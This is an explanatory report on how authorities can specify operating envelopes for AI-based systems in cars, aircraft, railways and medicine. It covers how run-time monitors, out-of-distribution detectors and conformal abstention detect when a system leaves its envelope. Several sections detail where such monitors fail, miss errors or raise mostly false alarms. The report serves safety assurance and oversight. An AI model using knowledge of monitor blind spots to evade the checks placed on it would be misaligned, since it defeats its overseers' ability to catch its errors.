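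The state could test reviewers' attention by adding fictional patients with known problems to their queue. Airport security software tests staff in a similar way by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary luggage. If reviewers caught 80 of 100 planted errors and objected to 2% of real renewals, the true rate of bad renewals would be about 2.5%, assuming the planted errors were about as hard to spot as real ones and all the objections were justified. Without such a test, nobody can tell whether reviewers agree with the AI more often because it has improved or because they have stopped looking closely.

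### A randomised comparison

Utah's pilots also lack a control group. A physician who questions 9% of the AI's renewals might question the same share of another physician's. The state's slides for the medical board suggest that reviewers disagreed with the AI no more than with each other, but that comparison used cases the AI had prepared.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), a study from Google researchers, compared a supervised chatbot with human clinicians. The chatbot took a patient's history and drafted a diagnosis and treatment plan, but was not allowed to give the patient individual medical advice. A primary care physician then edited the draft and made the decision. The researchers randomly assigned consultations to the chatbot, to nurse practitioners and physician assistants, or to primary care physicians, all working under the same restriction.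 Across 60 scenarios, blinded evaluators rated the chatbot's history-taking and plans above those of both human groups, and the final decisions after physician review were also better. Overseeing the chatbot took physicians less time than complete consultations had taken in earlier work.

The patients were actors who communicated by text, which suits a chatbot better than it suits most clinicians. The human groups were also unused to taking a history without giving advice, and the researchers acknowledged that the design probably understated these groups' ability. The study is good evidence that an AI can prepare a case well for a supervisor, but weaker evidence about real patients, who may forget what drugs they take. It did not test the AI without a supervisor.

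Utah could run a similar trial with real refill requests. It would randomly assign each request to the AI or to a physician working as usual, and ask outside clinicians to judge the decisions without knowing who had made them. If 2% of the physicians' renewals raised a safety concern and the AI's true rate were twice as high, the trial would need about 1,140 decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Doctronic received 2,317 requests in nine months, which would have been just enough if nearly all of them had reached a decision.

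## How an operating envelope is specified

An authority that wants to rely on a trial such as Utah's has to write down which conditions the trial covered, because the results may not hold in others. Those conditions make up the operating envelope, the full set of conditions in which evidence shows that a system works acceptably and an authority allows it to run.

Engineers who build automated cars have the most practice at specifying operating envelopes. They call the conditions a system is designed to function in its operational design domain (ODD). The industry's definition, which Wiesbrock (2026) quotes in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, includes "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" as well as features of the road and traffic. A robotaxi's ODD might be the streets of one city, by day, in dry weather, with no motorways. An ODD records the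 conditions the designers intended the car to handle, so someone still has to show that it works in them.

### Designed for, expected and tested

A vehicle may have to operate in conditions that its designers did not plan for. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) therefore separates a system's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed for, from the "target operational domain", the conditions in the place where someone plans to use it. A shuttle bus might have an ODD that includes nothing heavier than moderate rain, while its route has a cloudburst every November. The standard calls the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment the "current operational domain".

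The standard is slightly confusing about whether the target domain or the ODD is larger. One paragraph describes the target domain as often larger, and another states that the ODD is expected to contain it. The first probably describes what happens in practice, and the second what a buyer should require. ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything a vehicle might meet, so the vehicle needs a fallback for when it detects that it has left its ODD.

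Tests usually cover a narrower range of conditions than the system was designed for or will meet in use. A car may be designed for snow and driven in a city that gets plenty of it, but its test record might contain only three snowy drives. An authority that approved the whole operational design domain (ODD) would then be trusting the designers' intentions about snow.

*Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (Josh H, John McD and colleagues, 2025) argues that railways should start by listing the hazards that any system will meet on a particular route, much as a human driver has to learn a route before driving it. On British main lines, for example, a driver must be able to see a signal four to eight seconds before passing it, which at 125 miles an hour means from 220 to 440 metres away. The researchers trained an image detector on a public railway dataset and tried it on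 signals 400 metres away, and it did not detect them. The check was small, but an authority would want to know about this kind of mismatch before a train runs.

### Writing the specification

ISO 34503 sorts driving conditions into three groups:

- Scenery is everything fixed in place, such as lanes, junctions, road surfaces, signs and roadworks. Traffic lights and movable bridges count as scenery because they stay where they are.
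- Environmental conditions include temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles and light, as well as data connections.
- Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

Britain's standards body, BSI, had used the same three groups in an earlier specification, PAS 1883. A shared list makes it harder for a developer to forget a whole category, and it lets a city council describe what it needs in the same terms manufacturers use to describe what they sell. Under ISO's format, the writer marks conditions as included, excluded or conditional on something else. The boundaries have to be objective, such as a rainfall limit in millimetres an hour, because an inspector and a manufacturer could disagree about whether a particular afternoon's rain was "light".

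The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted the idea to machine learning in a 2024 concept paper. The paper distinguishes an operational domain for the whole system from an ODD for the "AI/ML constituent", the part that contains the learned model. The constituent has its own ODD because the model's only input may be pixels, with no weather report. This ODD may include brightness, contrast and blur from a vibrating camera. Its ranges may be narrower than the whole system's if the model performs poorly in some conditions, or occasionally wider, because training on more extreme examples can improve performance within the normal range. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) also defines the domain through data, and contrasts this with the car industry's practice of starting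 from driving scenarios.

A system described by Pai (2025) in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* can serve as an example. A camera on a taxiing aircraft looks for "No Entry" signs and warns the pilots when they approach one. Engineers could specify its envelope in five steps:

1. They list the parameters. These would cover place (which airports), weather, light, users (crews who know what the alert means) and inputs (which camera, mounted where).
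2. They set a range for each one. The system has to recognise a sign from up to 85 metres away, and its designers assume a top speed of 30 knots, a pilot who reacts in three seconds and firm braking. On those figures the aircraft needs about 66 metres to stop. At 40 knots it would need about 97 metres, so the envelope has to include a speed limit.
3. They state forbidden combinations. They might accept rain and accept darkness but exclude rain after dark, when wet tarmac reflects the airport's lights. EASA's guidance allows for this by letting the range of one parameter depend on the value of another.
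4. They collect data to cover what remains. EASA suggests dividing the space of conditions into boxes and counting the examples in each.
5. They record the gaps. For every empty box, they either collect more data or remove those conditions from the envelope.

Torens and Gupta (2025), at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), give similar parameters for aircraft, including an altitude range, a geographical boundary and operation only between 10 am and 2 pm. Limiting the hours like this greatly reduces the operator's flying time, but it means the developer doesn't have to show that the system works at dusk.

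EASA asks experts to review the parameters, their ranges and how they depend on one another. It has given developers little help with specifying them, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), which proposes a standard set of tables. The guidance is not yet binding. EASA opened a three-month consultation on its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

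Medicine would need different lists. For software that reads scans, the equivalent of scenery might be the hospital and the type of scanner. The list would also have to cover image quality, the patient's age and the training of whoever acts on the result. A declared intended use already covers some of these conditions, and the hard stops in Utah's pilots, such as pregnancy, work as exclusions. But a phrase like "adult patients" leaves out many conditions that could affect the software, including the type of scanner.

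### Too many combinations

Filling the boxes in step four soon becomes impractical. If engineers choose ten parameters and divide each into five levels, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. At one minute per test, testing each one once would take more than 18 years.

Software testers often use pairwise coverage instead. They choose tests so that every level of each parameter appears at least once with every level of every other parameter. Ten parameters with five levels each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of levels, so there are 1,125 combinations to cover. Each test sets all ten parameters, so it covers 45 combinations. Covering any one pair takes at least 25 tests, and fewer than 50 well-chosen tests are enough to cover them all.

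Pairwise coverage works well if failures come from one condition or from two together, but much less well if they need three. The ten parameters have 15,000 three-way combinations of levels, and 50 tests can include at most 6,000 of them. A car that fails only when the sun is low, the road is wet and a cyclist is crossing could easily pass. Pairwise coverage also tests each combination very few times, so it can find faults but can't establish a low failure rate.

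### One harder condition at a time

The drone that Tate and colleagues used as an example in 2016 shows how an authority could widen an envelope gradually. High wind pushes the drone off its planned route and also makes its estimates of its own speed less accurate. Over flat ground this matters little, but among trees, buildings and utility poles it can cause a crash. They suggested licensing the drone in this order:

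| | Flat ground | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Light wind | First licence | Second stage |
| Heavier wind | Second stage | Last, with the licence for general operations |

At the second stage, the drone can hold a licence for heavier wind, a licence for obstacles, or both, but it may not face both conditions at once. Suppose it stays within one metre of its planned path in light wind and within four metres in heavier wind, and plans to pass three metres from any tree. It would pass a test among trees in light wind and a test over open ground in heavier wind. But it could hit a tree in heavier wind, so passing the two tests separately doesn't show that it can fly safely in both conditions at once.

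The gradual approach lets the owner use the drone while testing continues, and early results show which evidence is relevant to the harder conditions. Tate and colleagues would treat control the same way, since a drone under close human control will probably be licensed before one that flies alone. It is difficult to know which conditions interact. Wind and trees are an obvious pair, but engineers may not think to test a drone's camera and radio together.

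### Counting what the tests have covered

A group at DLR worked through the counting for an experimental system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) describe its situation with five variables: the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until they are closest, and the advice the system last gave. They divided each variable into levels, then cut the number of combinations in stages:

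| Stage | Combinations |
|---|---|
| All five variables | 55,296,000 |
| Without the last advice and the other aircraft's vertical speed | 192,000 |
| Without cases judged unable to lead to a conflict | 76,416 |
| Covered by existing data | 2,001 |

The third stage uses physics to remove cases that engineers need not test. The aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet a minute, so if the two aircraft will be closest in ten seconds, they can close at most 533 feet of vertical distance. Stefani and colleagues count anything under 100 feet as a near miss, so aircraft more than 633 feet apart vertically cannot have one in that time. The researchers also removed cases in which the aircraft were moving apart.

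The existing data contained almost two million recorded states but covered only 2.62% of the remaining combinations. Nobody had designed the earlier simulations to cover the envelope, and they repeatedly visited the same few situations. The method's most useful product is the list of combinations with no data, which engineers can turn into new tests.

Most of the reduction came from dropping two variables. One was the other aircraft's vertical speed, which the researchers could ignore because that aircraft flew level in all their scenarios. Real aircraft also climb and descend, and restoring the variable would multiply the 192,000 combinations by 32. Without it, the figures apply only to an envelope in which other aircraft fly level.

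The rule about aircraft moving apart also seems to exclude too much. Two aircraft 45 feet apart and separating at 100 feet a minute will be only about 53 feet apart five seconds later, which is still a near miss by the paper's threshold. The researchers write that their method keeps every safety-relevant combination, but the rule would exclude this one. An authority would need to check each exclusion as carefully as it checks the tests.

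Even full coverage would be modest evidence of safety. Stefani and colleagues count a combination as covered once a single recorded state falls within it, whether or not the system gave good advice, and they call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. As with the drugs in Utah, a single correct answer for a combination would be very weak evidence of the failure rate there.

### Drawing the envelope from data

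The methods so far begin with experts, who may not know how conditions depend on each other. In January 2026, another DLR paper proposed working in the opposite direction, from recorded conditions to a boundary. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded condition as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. They give every point a bell-shaped zone of influence, which is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 further away. For any new condition x, the influences α₁, α₂ and so on combine into one score:

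α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two recorded points each have an influence of 0.6 on a new condition, and the others have none, the condition's score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The condition is inside the envelope if its score reaches a threshold. For one of the collision-avoidance systems the researchers tested, the threshold was 0.9923, so a new condition would need six recorded points with an influence of 0.6 each to be inside. The typical gap between neighbouring points determines the width of their zones of influence. If engineers know that a condition is outside the envelope, the method shrinks the most influential zones nearby until the condition's score is low enough to exclude it.

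The researchers tested this method on two collision-avoidance systems whose true ODDs they knew. More than 99% of the sampled conditions that the method placed inside the envelope belonged there. But it included only 59% of the valid conditions for the system that gives vertical advice and 46% for the one that gives horizontal advice, mostly because the recorded data did not cover large parts of the ODD. For a safety authority, excluding valid conditions is a better mistake than including invalid ones, but a system that often refuses to operate in valid conditions may not be worth buying.

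The method did much better than a convex hull, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data. A convex hull includes any empty region surrounded by data. When the researchers excluded one region, the hull wrongly included 54.7% of the test points from it. Their method included 4.2%, and 0.55% after they supplied examples from the region as forbidden conditions.

However, data can only show where a system has been. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the envelope includes dangerous conditions if they were recorded and leaves out safe ones that were not. If drivers often speed on a certain road, speeding there would count as normal operation. The researchers therefore present the result as one piece of evidence to use alongside expert judgement. It may be most useful for finding where the experts and the data disagree. If experts include night flights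 but the data contain almost none, either the experts' list is too broad or the system needs more testing at night.

### How often each condition occurs

A boundary specifies which conditions may occur but not how often, and a model's failure rate depends on both. Wiesbrock explains this with software that tells cats from dogs and classifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs correctly. Two testers could both test this software properly and get different results. One who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so German users would get 90.7%.

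Pai gives the general formula. For each possible input, take the probability that it occurs and count it only if the model gets it wrong. The sum is the model's probability of failure:

P(failure) = Σ P(x), summed over every input x that the model gets wrong

A requirement such as "fails less than once in 10,000 uses" has no definite meaning until someone states how often each input occurs. The life of a component that wears out similarly depends on how people use it, but a learned model may go from reliable to unreliable merely because people start using it in another town.

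The airport camera shows how this affects a safety target. The analysis that Pai builds on allows the model at most four missed alerts in 10,000 flights. An aircraft meets two "No Entry" signs on an average flight, so Pai halves the target to two missed alerts in 10,000 encounters with a sign. At an airport where aircraft passed eight signs per flight, the same reasoning would require 0.5 in 10,000, so a model that just met Pai's target would not be good enough there.

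In September 2026, Wiesbrock proposed adding these frequencies to the specification. Engineers first write an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur, their properties and the relations between them. The list divides the ODD into classes, such as "black dog" or "tight curve on a regional line in rain", and each class gets a probability. For example, if three in seven animal pictures show a dog and a third of those dogs are black, one in seven shows a black dog. Testers then draw test cases at random according to these probabilities.

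Real domains have too many classes for anyone to fill in every number by hand. Wiesbrock therefore specifies only simple frequencies, such as how often it rains, and rules for how one thing affects another, such as high-speed lines having no tight curves. An algorithm then calculates the combined probabilities. His main example is a self-driving train, with a model that covers track, signals, weather, road crossings and other traffic.

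Because the test cases now resemble real use, ordinary statistics can determine how many are needed. Suppose the limit is a 1% failure rate and developers expect the true rate to be 0.5%. Wiesbrock's formula gives about 3,130 cases if the tester wants at most a 5% chance of rejecting a system that is as good as expected and a 5% chance of passing one that just misses the limit. The rule of three requires only 300 cases, but it allows no failures, and a system with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass only about 22% of the time.

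Wiesbrock criticises pairwise and similar methods because they ignore how often conditions occur, and cites his group's earlier experiments in which even rough probabilities gave better results. He is right that frequency matters for estimating an overall failure rate. But tests that match real use include few examples of rare conditions, which may be the most dangerous. If thick fog occurs 1% of the time, 1,000 representative tests will include about ten in fog. Stefani and colleagues want every relevant combination tested, however unlikely, which seems the safer starting point for a system that can kill people.

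Testers can do both. They could run 300 tests in fog, measure the failure rate there, and then give fog a weight of only 1% when they calculate the overall rate. Wiesbrock uses the same kind of reweighting to reinterpret old test results. Reweighting requires reasonably accurate estimates of how often each condition occurs, which a developer may have for weather but probably not for children running into the road.

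A system can also meet an average requirement while serving one group badly. Wiesbrock imagines a train that must detect people on the track and may fail to detect at most one in 100 million. It fails to detect one light-skinned person in 10 billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average just about meets the requirement, even though the train is 200 times as likely to miss a dark-skinned person. The specification therefore has to set a limit for each group as well as an overall one.

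### Conditions that nobody can list

Asking for a full specification of a machine-learning system's operating conditions is awkward, since engineers often choose machine learning because they cannot write one. If they could list everything a pedestrian might look like, they might not need to train a network on photographs. EASA partly concedes this, writing that it is "impossible to codify all possible sets of backgrounds on images".

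Engineers reply that an envelope describes circumstances and need not describe appearances. "Dry, in daylight, below 30 knots" doesn't specify which pixels make up a sign, but pilots can check it and inspectors can enforce it. This answer works well for weather, place and speed, but it is less convincing when the model reacts to something nobody thought to list, such as a sticker on the sign. Stefani and colleagues note the related problem that two conditions may be close together on the engineers' list but look very different to the network.

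Statistical checks can help detect conditions that the list leaves out. EASA's concept paper describes a function that estimates the probability that a set of images comes from the same source as the training data. Engineers do not have to name the unusual feature, and they can test the function on unlabelled images. But they still have to supply unfamiliar examples for the test, and the function may miss kinds of unusual images that those examples don't include.

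Another approach is to restrict where the system operates. Josh H and colleagues argue that a railway line barely changes from day to day, apart from weather, light and the occasional obstacle, so engineers can study each route separately. Permits that limit driverless cars to named roads have a similar effect. However, every new route needs more work, which takes away some of the advantage of a system that can learn. It is also hard to see what the equivalent of a fixed route would be for a language model that accepts any question.

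So the objection is strong against anyone who claims to have a complete specification, but an incomplete one is still useful if engineers keep looking for what is missing. Wiesbrock suggests that they keep dividing a class of conditions until the system is about equally likely to fail anywhere within it. Suppose the airport camera misses 1% of signs in dry daylight, and nearly all of those misses happen when the sun is low. Then "dry daylight" is too broad a class, and engineers should add the height of the sun to the list of conditions.

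## Detecting when a system leaves its envelope

Once an authority has approved an operating envelope, the system or its operator has to detect when conditions fall outside it. An image classifier usually keeps producing answers when this happens, for example in thick fog, and often does so with high confidence. Engineers therefore add a run-time monitor, which computes a score or checks a rule using sensor readings or the model's input, internal values or output. If the result crosses a limit, the monitor triggers a fallback.

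*Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) proposed that a system carry a "safety model", which holds the limits and assumptions from its certification, and a "self model", which describes how each component should behave. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, the system could stop relying on it, change its task or alert an operator. A sensor that reports on time but wrongly is harder to detect. The name "self-certification" is a little misleading, because the system would only check that it was still within its certified bounds and could not extend them. Aviation guidance now requires some of this. Torens and Gupta list requirements to monitor environmental conditions during operation and check that they match the training data.

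### Conditions, inputs and answers

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors by what they check. In plainer names than the paper's, they are:

- A condition monitor compares measurable circumstances, such as position or visibility, with the written operational design domain (ODD). Its rules are simple enough for engineers to verify, but it often needs sensors that the model itself does not use.
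- A familiarity monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data, whatever the model makes of it.
- A model monitor looks for signs in the network's internal values or output that this particular answer is wrong.

An aircraft with a dirty camera lens may still be flying in a permitted place and permitted weather, so a condition monitor would not detect a problem. A familiarity monitor might reject the blurred image, even though the model may have read it correctly. A model can also misread an ordinary image, and only a model monitor has much chance of detecting that error.

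### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each kind on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Only 64% of their 12,212 synthetic training images were inside the ODD, so they discarded the rest. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as wrong if the network missed the runway, drew its box too inaccurately or marked a runway that wasn't there.

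The condition monitor checked whether the aircraft was inside a cone of normal approach positions, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, and at a normal angle. It could not check the weather, because the dataset had no weather data. The familiarity monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, edge content and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are), and rejected images whose values were extreme compared with the training set. For the model monitor, the researchers recorded the values in the network's last layer whenever it was right during training, grouped them, and drew a box around each group. The monitor rejected any detection whose values fell outside all the boxes.

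The results below are for every 1,000 images. The last column follows from the others.

| Monitor | Wrong images rejected | Wrong images accepted | Correct images rejected | Share of accepted images that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Condition | 46 | 156 | 159 | 19.6% |
| Familiarity | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19.9% |
| Model | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% |

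Together the monitors rejected almost half of the images the network got wrong, but they also rejected 39% of those it got right. The error rate on the remaining images was nearly as high as the 20.2% that random rejection would have left, so the condition and familiarity monitors were hardly better than chance at finding errors. This test is slightly unfair to the condition monitor, because an authority that has approved landings only within the cone wants the system to stop relying on images from outside it, even when the network is right.

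The familiarity monitor did better when the researchers damaged the images. With the heaviest random noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the familiarity monitor rejected every image. The model monitor caught few of these errors, perhaps because the noise also disturbed the internal values it relied on. But the familiarity monitor rejected about 95% of images in heavy artificial fog, although the network was right on 71% of them. With a medium frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the familiarity monitor caught less than a sixth of these errors.

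Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many good inputs for safety-critical use. They judged each image separately, but a landing aircraft takes a stream of images and could do without a few. Better model monitors may also help. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the network's internal representation contains the meaningful features it has been shown to rely on, and discarding the answer if they are missing.

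### Measuring distance from the training data

Most detectors of unfamiliar inputs use the network's own features, which are the numbers it computes from an input just before choosing an answer. A common method is the Mahalanobis distance. In the version that Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe, the score for an input x is equivalent to

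D(x) = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here z is the list of features for x, μ_c is the average list for training examples of class c, and Σ describes how much the features vary, separately and together. The formula measures how far the input is from the nearest class, giving more weight to deviations in features that normally vary little. Suppose two features vary independently, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 10. An input that differs from the class average by 5 units on the first feature alone scores 25, while the same difference on the second alone scores 0.25. The monitor raises an alarm when D(x) exceeds a threshold.

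*Mahalanobis++* (2025) describes a flaw in the method. Inputs whose features are all small tend to get a low score whether or not they are familiar. Rescaling every feature vector to the same length largely fixes this.

Li and colleagues make a deeper objection that a network learns only the features its task requires. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it pictures of dogs. The Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped.

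An authority might approve fracture-detection software for adults only. The network may compute much the same features from a child's wrist as from an adult's, so checking the patient's date of birth would be a far more reliable way to enforce the licence than relying on those features.

Detectors' performance also varies a great deal between kinds of image. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, tested 24 detectors on tissue slides, surgical video and brain scans. On inputs moderately different from the training data, the Mahalanobis method averaged 0.786, and the standard method based on the model's confidence averaged 0.532. A Mahalanobis variant that used several layers of the network reached 0.961, but largely by detecting differences in scanners and colours. It did much worse on a different type of cell imaged with the same scanner at the same hospital. A network could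 also be more confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. One trained on gallbladder operations averaged 79% confidence when it identified a grasping tool in familiar images, and 94% when it gave the same answer for images of robotic surgery on pigs.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if inputs outside the envelope are rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is outside, and the detector catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 inputs:

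- 100 are outside the envelope, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are inside, and the detector flags 4,995 of them.

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 1.9%, are right. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector would have to flag fewer than one in 1,000 of the inputs inside the envelope. If one input in ten were outside, 68% of the original detector's alarms would be right. A developer who tests a monitor on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs will therefore see a larger share of correct alarms than the monitor would produce where unfamiliar inputs are rare.

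The detector in this example is also better than many real ones. A detector that catches 95% of inputs outside the envelope and wrongly flags 5% of those inside it must have an AUROC of at least 0.90. In Gutbrod and colleagues' tests on moderately different inputs, the ordinary Mahalanobis method reached 0.90 only on the brain scans.

Whether false alarms matter depends on how disruptive each one is. A refill service can send 5% of its requests to a doctor unnecessarily. At the same rate, a camera that takes ten images a second would produce a false alarm every two seconds, and a car couldn't stop that often. Engineers could require three flagged images in a row before the system raises an alarm. If the errors were independent, false alarms would fall to about one in 8,000, and the detector would still catch 86% of the real cases. But consecutive images share the same light and the same dirt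 on the lens, so a false alarm on one will often recur on the next.

### Setting a threshold for abstention

Conformal prediction is a way to choose when a model should abstain, meaning that it gives no answer of its own. The usual version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Testers collect n labelled cases that the model did not train on, called the calibration set.
2. They give each case a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct answer.
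3. They choose a tolerable miss rate, α, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold q is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 cases and α = 10%, it is the 900th.
4. For a new case, the system lists every answer whose score is no higher than q.

The guarantee is

P(the correct answer is on the list) ≥ 1 − α

Suppose q is 0.8, so the list includes every answer with a probability of at least 20%. If a model gives pneumonia 70%, fluid 25% and a normal scan 5%, the list has two answers and the system passes the case to a radiologist. If it gives pneumonia 90%, the list has one answer and the system can report it.

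The 90% is an average over all cases, including those where the system abstains. If it answers alone in 500 cases out of 1,000 and all 100 misses are among them, one in five of its unsupervised answers is wrong. An authority would care most about that error rate, and the guarantee doesn't limit it to 10%. A related method, conformal risk control, limits the average of a chosen loss instead. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) suggests using a loss that penalises both errors and abstentions.

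Both methods assume that the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, as if they had all been shuffled together. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls violations of this assumption "all too common". In one experiment in *CLEAR* (2025), a basic conformal method designed for 90% coverage achieved at most about 70% for inputs far from the centre of the data. The guarantee can fail even if the images themselves don't change. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that a different mix of diagnoses was enough to break it. The mix might change in this way when software moves from a general clinic to a cancer centre. If the new mix is known from patient records, testers can reweight the calibration cases to match it.

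So the guarantee can fail just when a system leaves its envelope. Conformal prediction is better suited to ambiguous cases within the envelope. *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026), a study of drug-like molecules, supports this. More of the model's abstentions went to molecules in regions where the measured values varied a lot than to molecules with new core structures. For one chemical property, coverage fell below its target on new structures, and calibrating on other new structures restored it.

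### Monitors at a new hospital

Testing monitors on artificial blur and noise makes them look better than they are. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten methods of estimating a model's accuracy on unlabelled data, using 1,444 models and 29 test sets. The methods worked on some shifts, such as artificial corruptions, but not reliably on complex real ones.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) studied a real shift between hospitals in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi, with 303,768 decisions per network. At the new sites the networks still ranked patients well, giving higher scores to those who had a condition, but the cut-offs chosen at the first hospital did not transfer. One network detected 42.4% of cases of fluid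 in the lung tissue at the first hospital and 0.8% at Stanford.

The networks' confidence gave some warning of false positives, with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.69 across the sites. In Hanoi, 56.6% of one network's positive findings were false. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42.1%, still far too high to act on the findings without a radiologist. Chapagai and colleagues also tested saliency maps, the heatmaps that show which parts of an image influenced the answer. Adding them to a confidence-based detector improved its AUROC negligibly at best, and for one network in Hanoi it made the detector worse. Hospitals that rely on a radiologist to spot errors from heatmaps should probably reconsider that practice.

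Combining results from several hospitals can make a poor monitor look good. Suppose a model fails on 30% of scans at a hospital with an old scanner and 2% at another. A monitor that only recognised the old scanner would look useful in the combined results, but staff at either hospital couldn't use it to decide which scans to check. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) therefore recommends reporting results within each site as well as across all of them.

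Some monitors miss certain failures because of how they work. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) describes a detector that examines the area a model has outlined as a tumour. If the model outlines nothing, the detector has nothing to examine, so a completely missed tumour needs a separate check. The paper recommends the detector as a "screening component rather than a standalone safety guarantee", and it is sensible to treat other monitors the same way.

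### What happens after an alarm

The simplest fallback is refusal. Software that reads scans can withhold its answer and refer the case to a person, with little harm if the patient can wait. A moving driverless car has to act instead. It can slow down and stop, though a stopped car on a motorway is itself a hazard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a proposed amendment to the draft United Nations regulation on automated driving that would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with a phrase about fallback to a "mitigated" risk condition. The new wording is more realistic, because stopping reduces the risk without removing it.

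An aircraft can't stop in the air, so it needs a backup that keeps it flying. This can be a second controller that holds the aircraft level or climbs away from the runway, and has few enough rules that engineers can verify it in full. The backup must not depend on the component that has failed. It must also take over early enough to recover, because a controller that can climb away from a height of 100 metres may not be able to do so from 10.

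Handing over to a person takes time as well. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on cars that drive themselves but ask the driver to take over when they reach their limits. It measured takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one collection of 520 cases, the average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels 83 metres in 2.72 seconds and 605 metres in 19.79 seconds. Most drivers respond fairly quickly but a minority take much longer, so a car that allows only the average time will endanger the slower ones.

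A longer warning helps up to a point. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites experiments in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' notice but most safely with seven, and understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds. Liang and colleagues add that drivers may mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm and ignore it. To give seven seconds' notice at 110 kilometres an hour, a monitor has to detect the edge of the envelope 214 metres ahead, so detecting fog once the car is already in it is too late.

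The system may also fail to issue a takeover request. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) recreated two real crashes on a test track, one on a sharp bend and one with a stationary obstacle. Neither of the two cars tested, which came from different manufacturers, issued a takeover prompt in any run, although they gave other warnings in some. Both had driver-assistance systems, which require the driver to watch the road throughout, so the result does not show how more automated cars would perform. The paper estimates that drivers needed at least 4.12 seconds to respond to an obstacle and 1.87 seconds to correct the steering. The two test drivers were experienced and knew the procedure, so an ordinary driver would probably need longer.

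### What an authority could require of a monitor

An authority could start by asking the developer to name the monitor that checks each condition in the approved envelope. Some conditions will have no monitor, as with the weather in the runway experiment. For each of these, the developer would have to add a sensor, make a person responsible for the check, or give up the claim that the system stays within that limit.

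The authority should also ask for test results from the place of use, covering both real and artificial changes in equipment and in patients or roads. Three figures matter most: the share of the system's errors that the monitor catches, the share of good inputs it rejects, and the error rate among the inputs it accepts. That error rate should be clearly lower than it would be if the monitor had rejected the same number of inputs at random. Developers should fix the monitor's threshold before the test and recalibrate it with local cases at each new site.

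Such a test can require many labelled cases. By the rule of three, a monitor must catch 60 errors out of 60 to show that it misses no more than 5% of them. If the system is wrong in 1% of cases, testers need about 6,000 labelled cases to find 60 errors. Labelling that many may be impractical for a small clinic, and the authority would then have to keep a person checking the system's answers instead of relying on the monitor.

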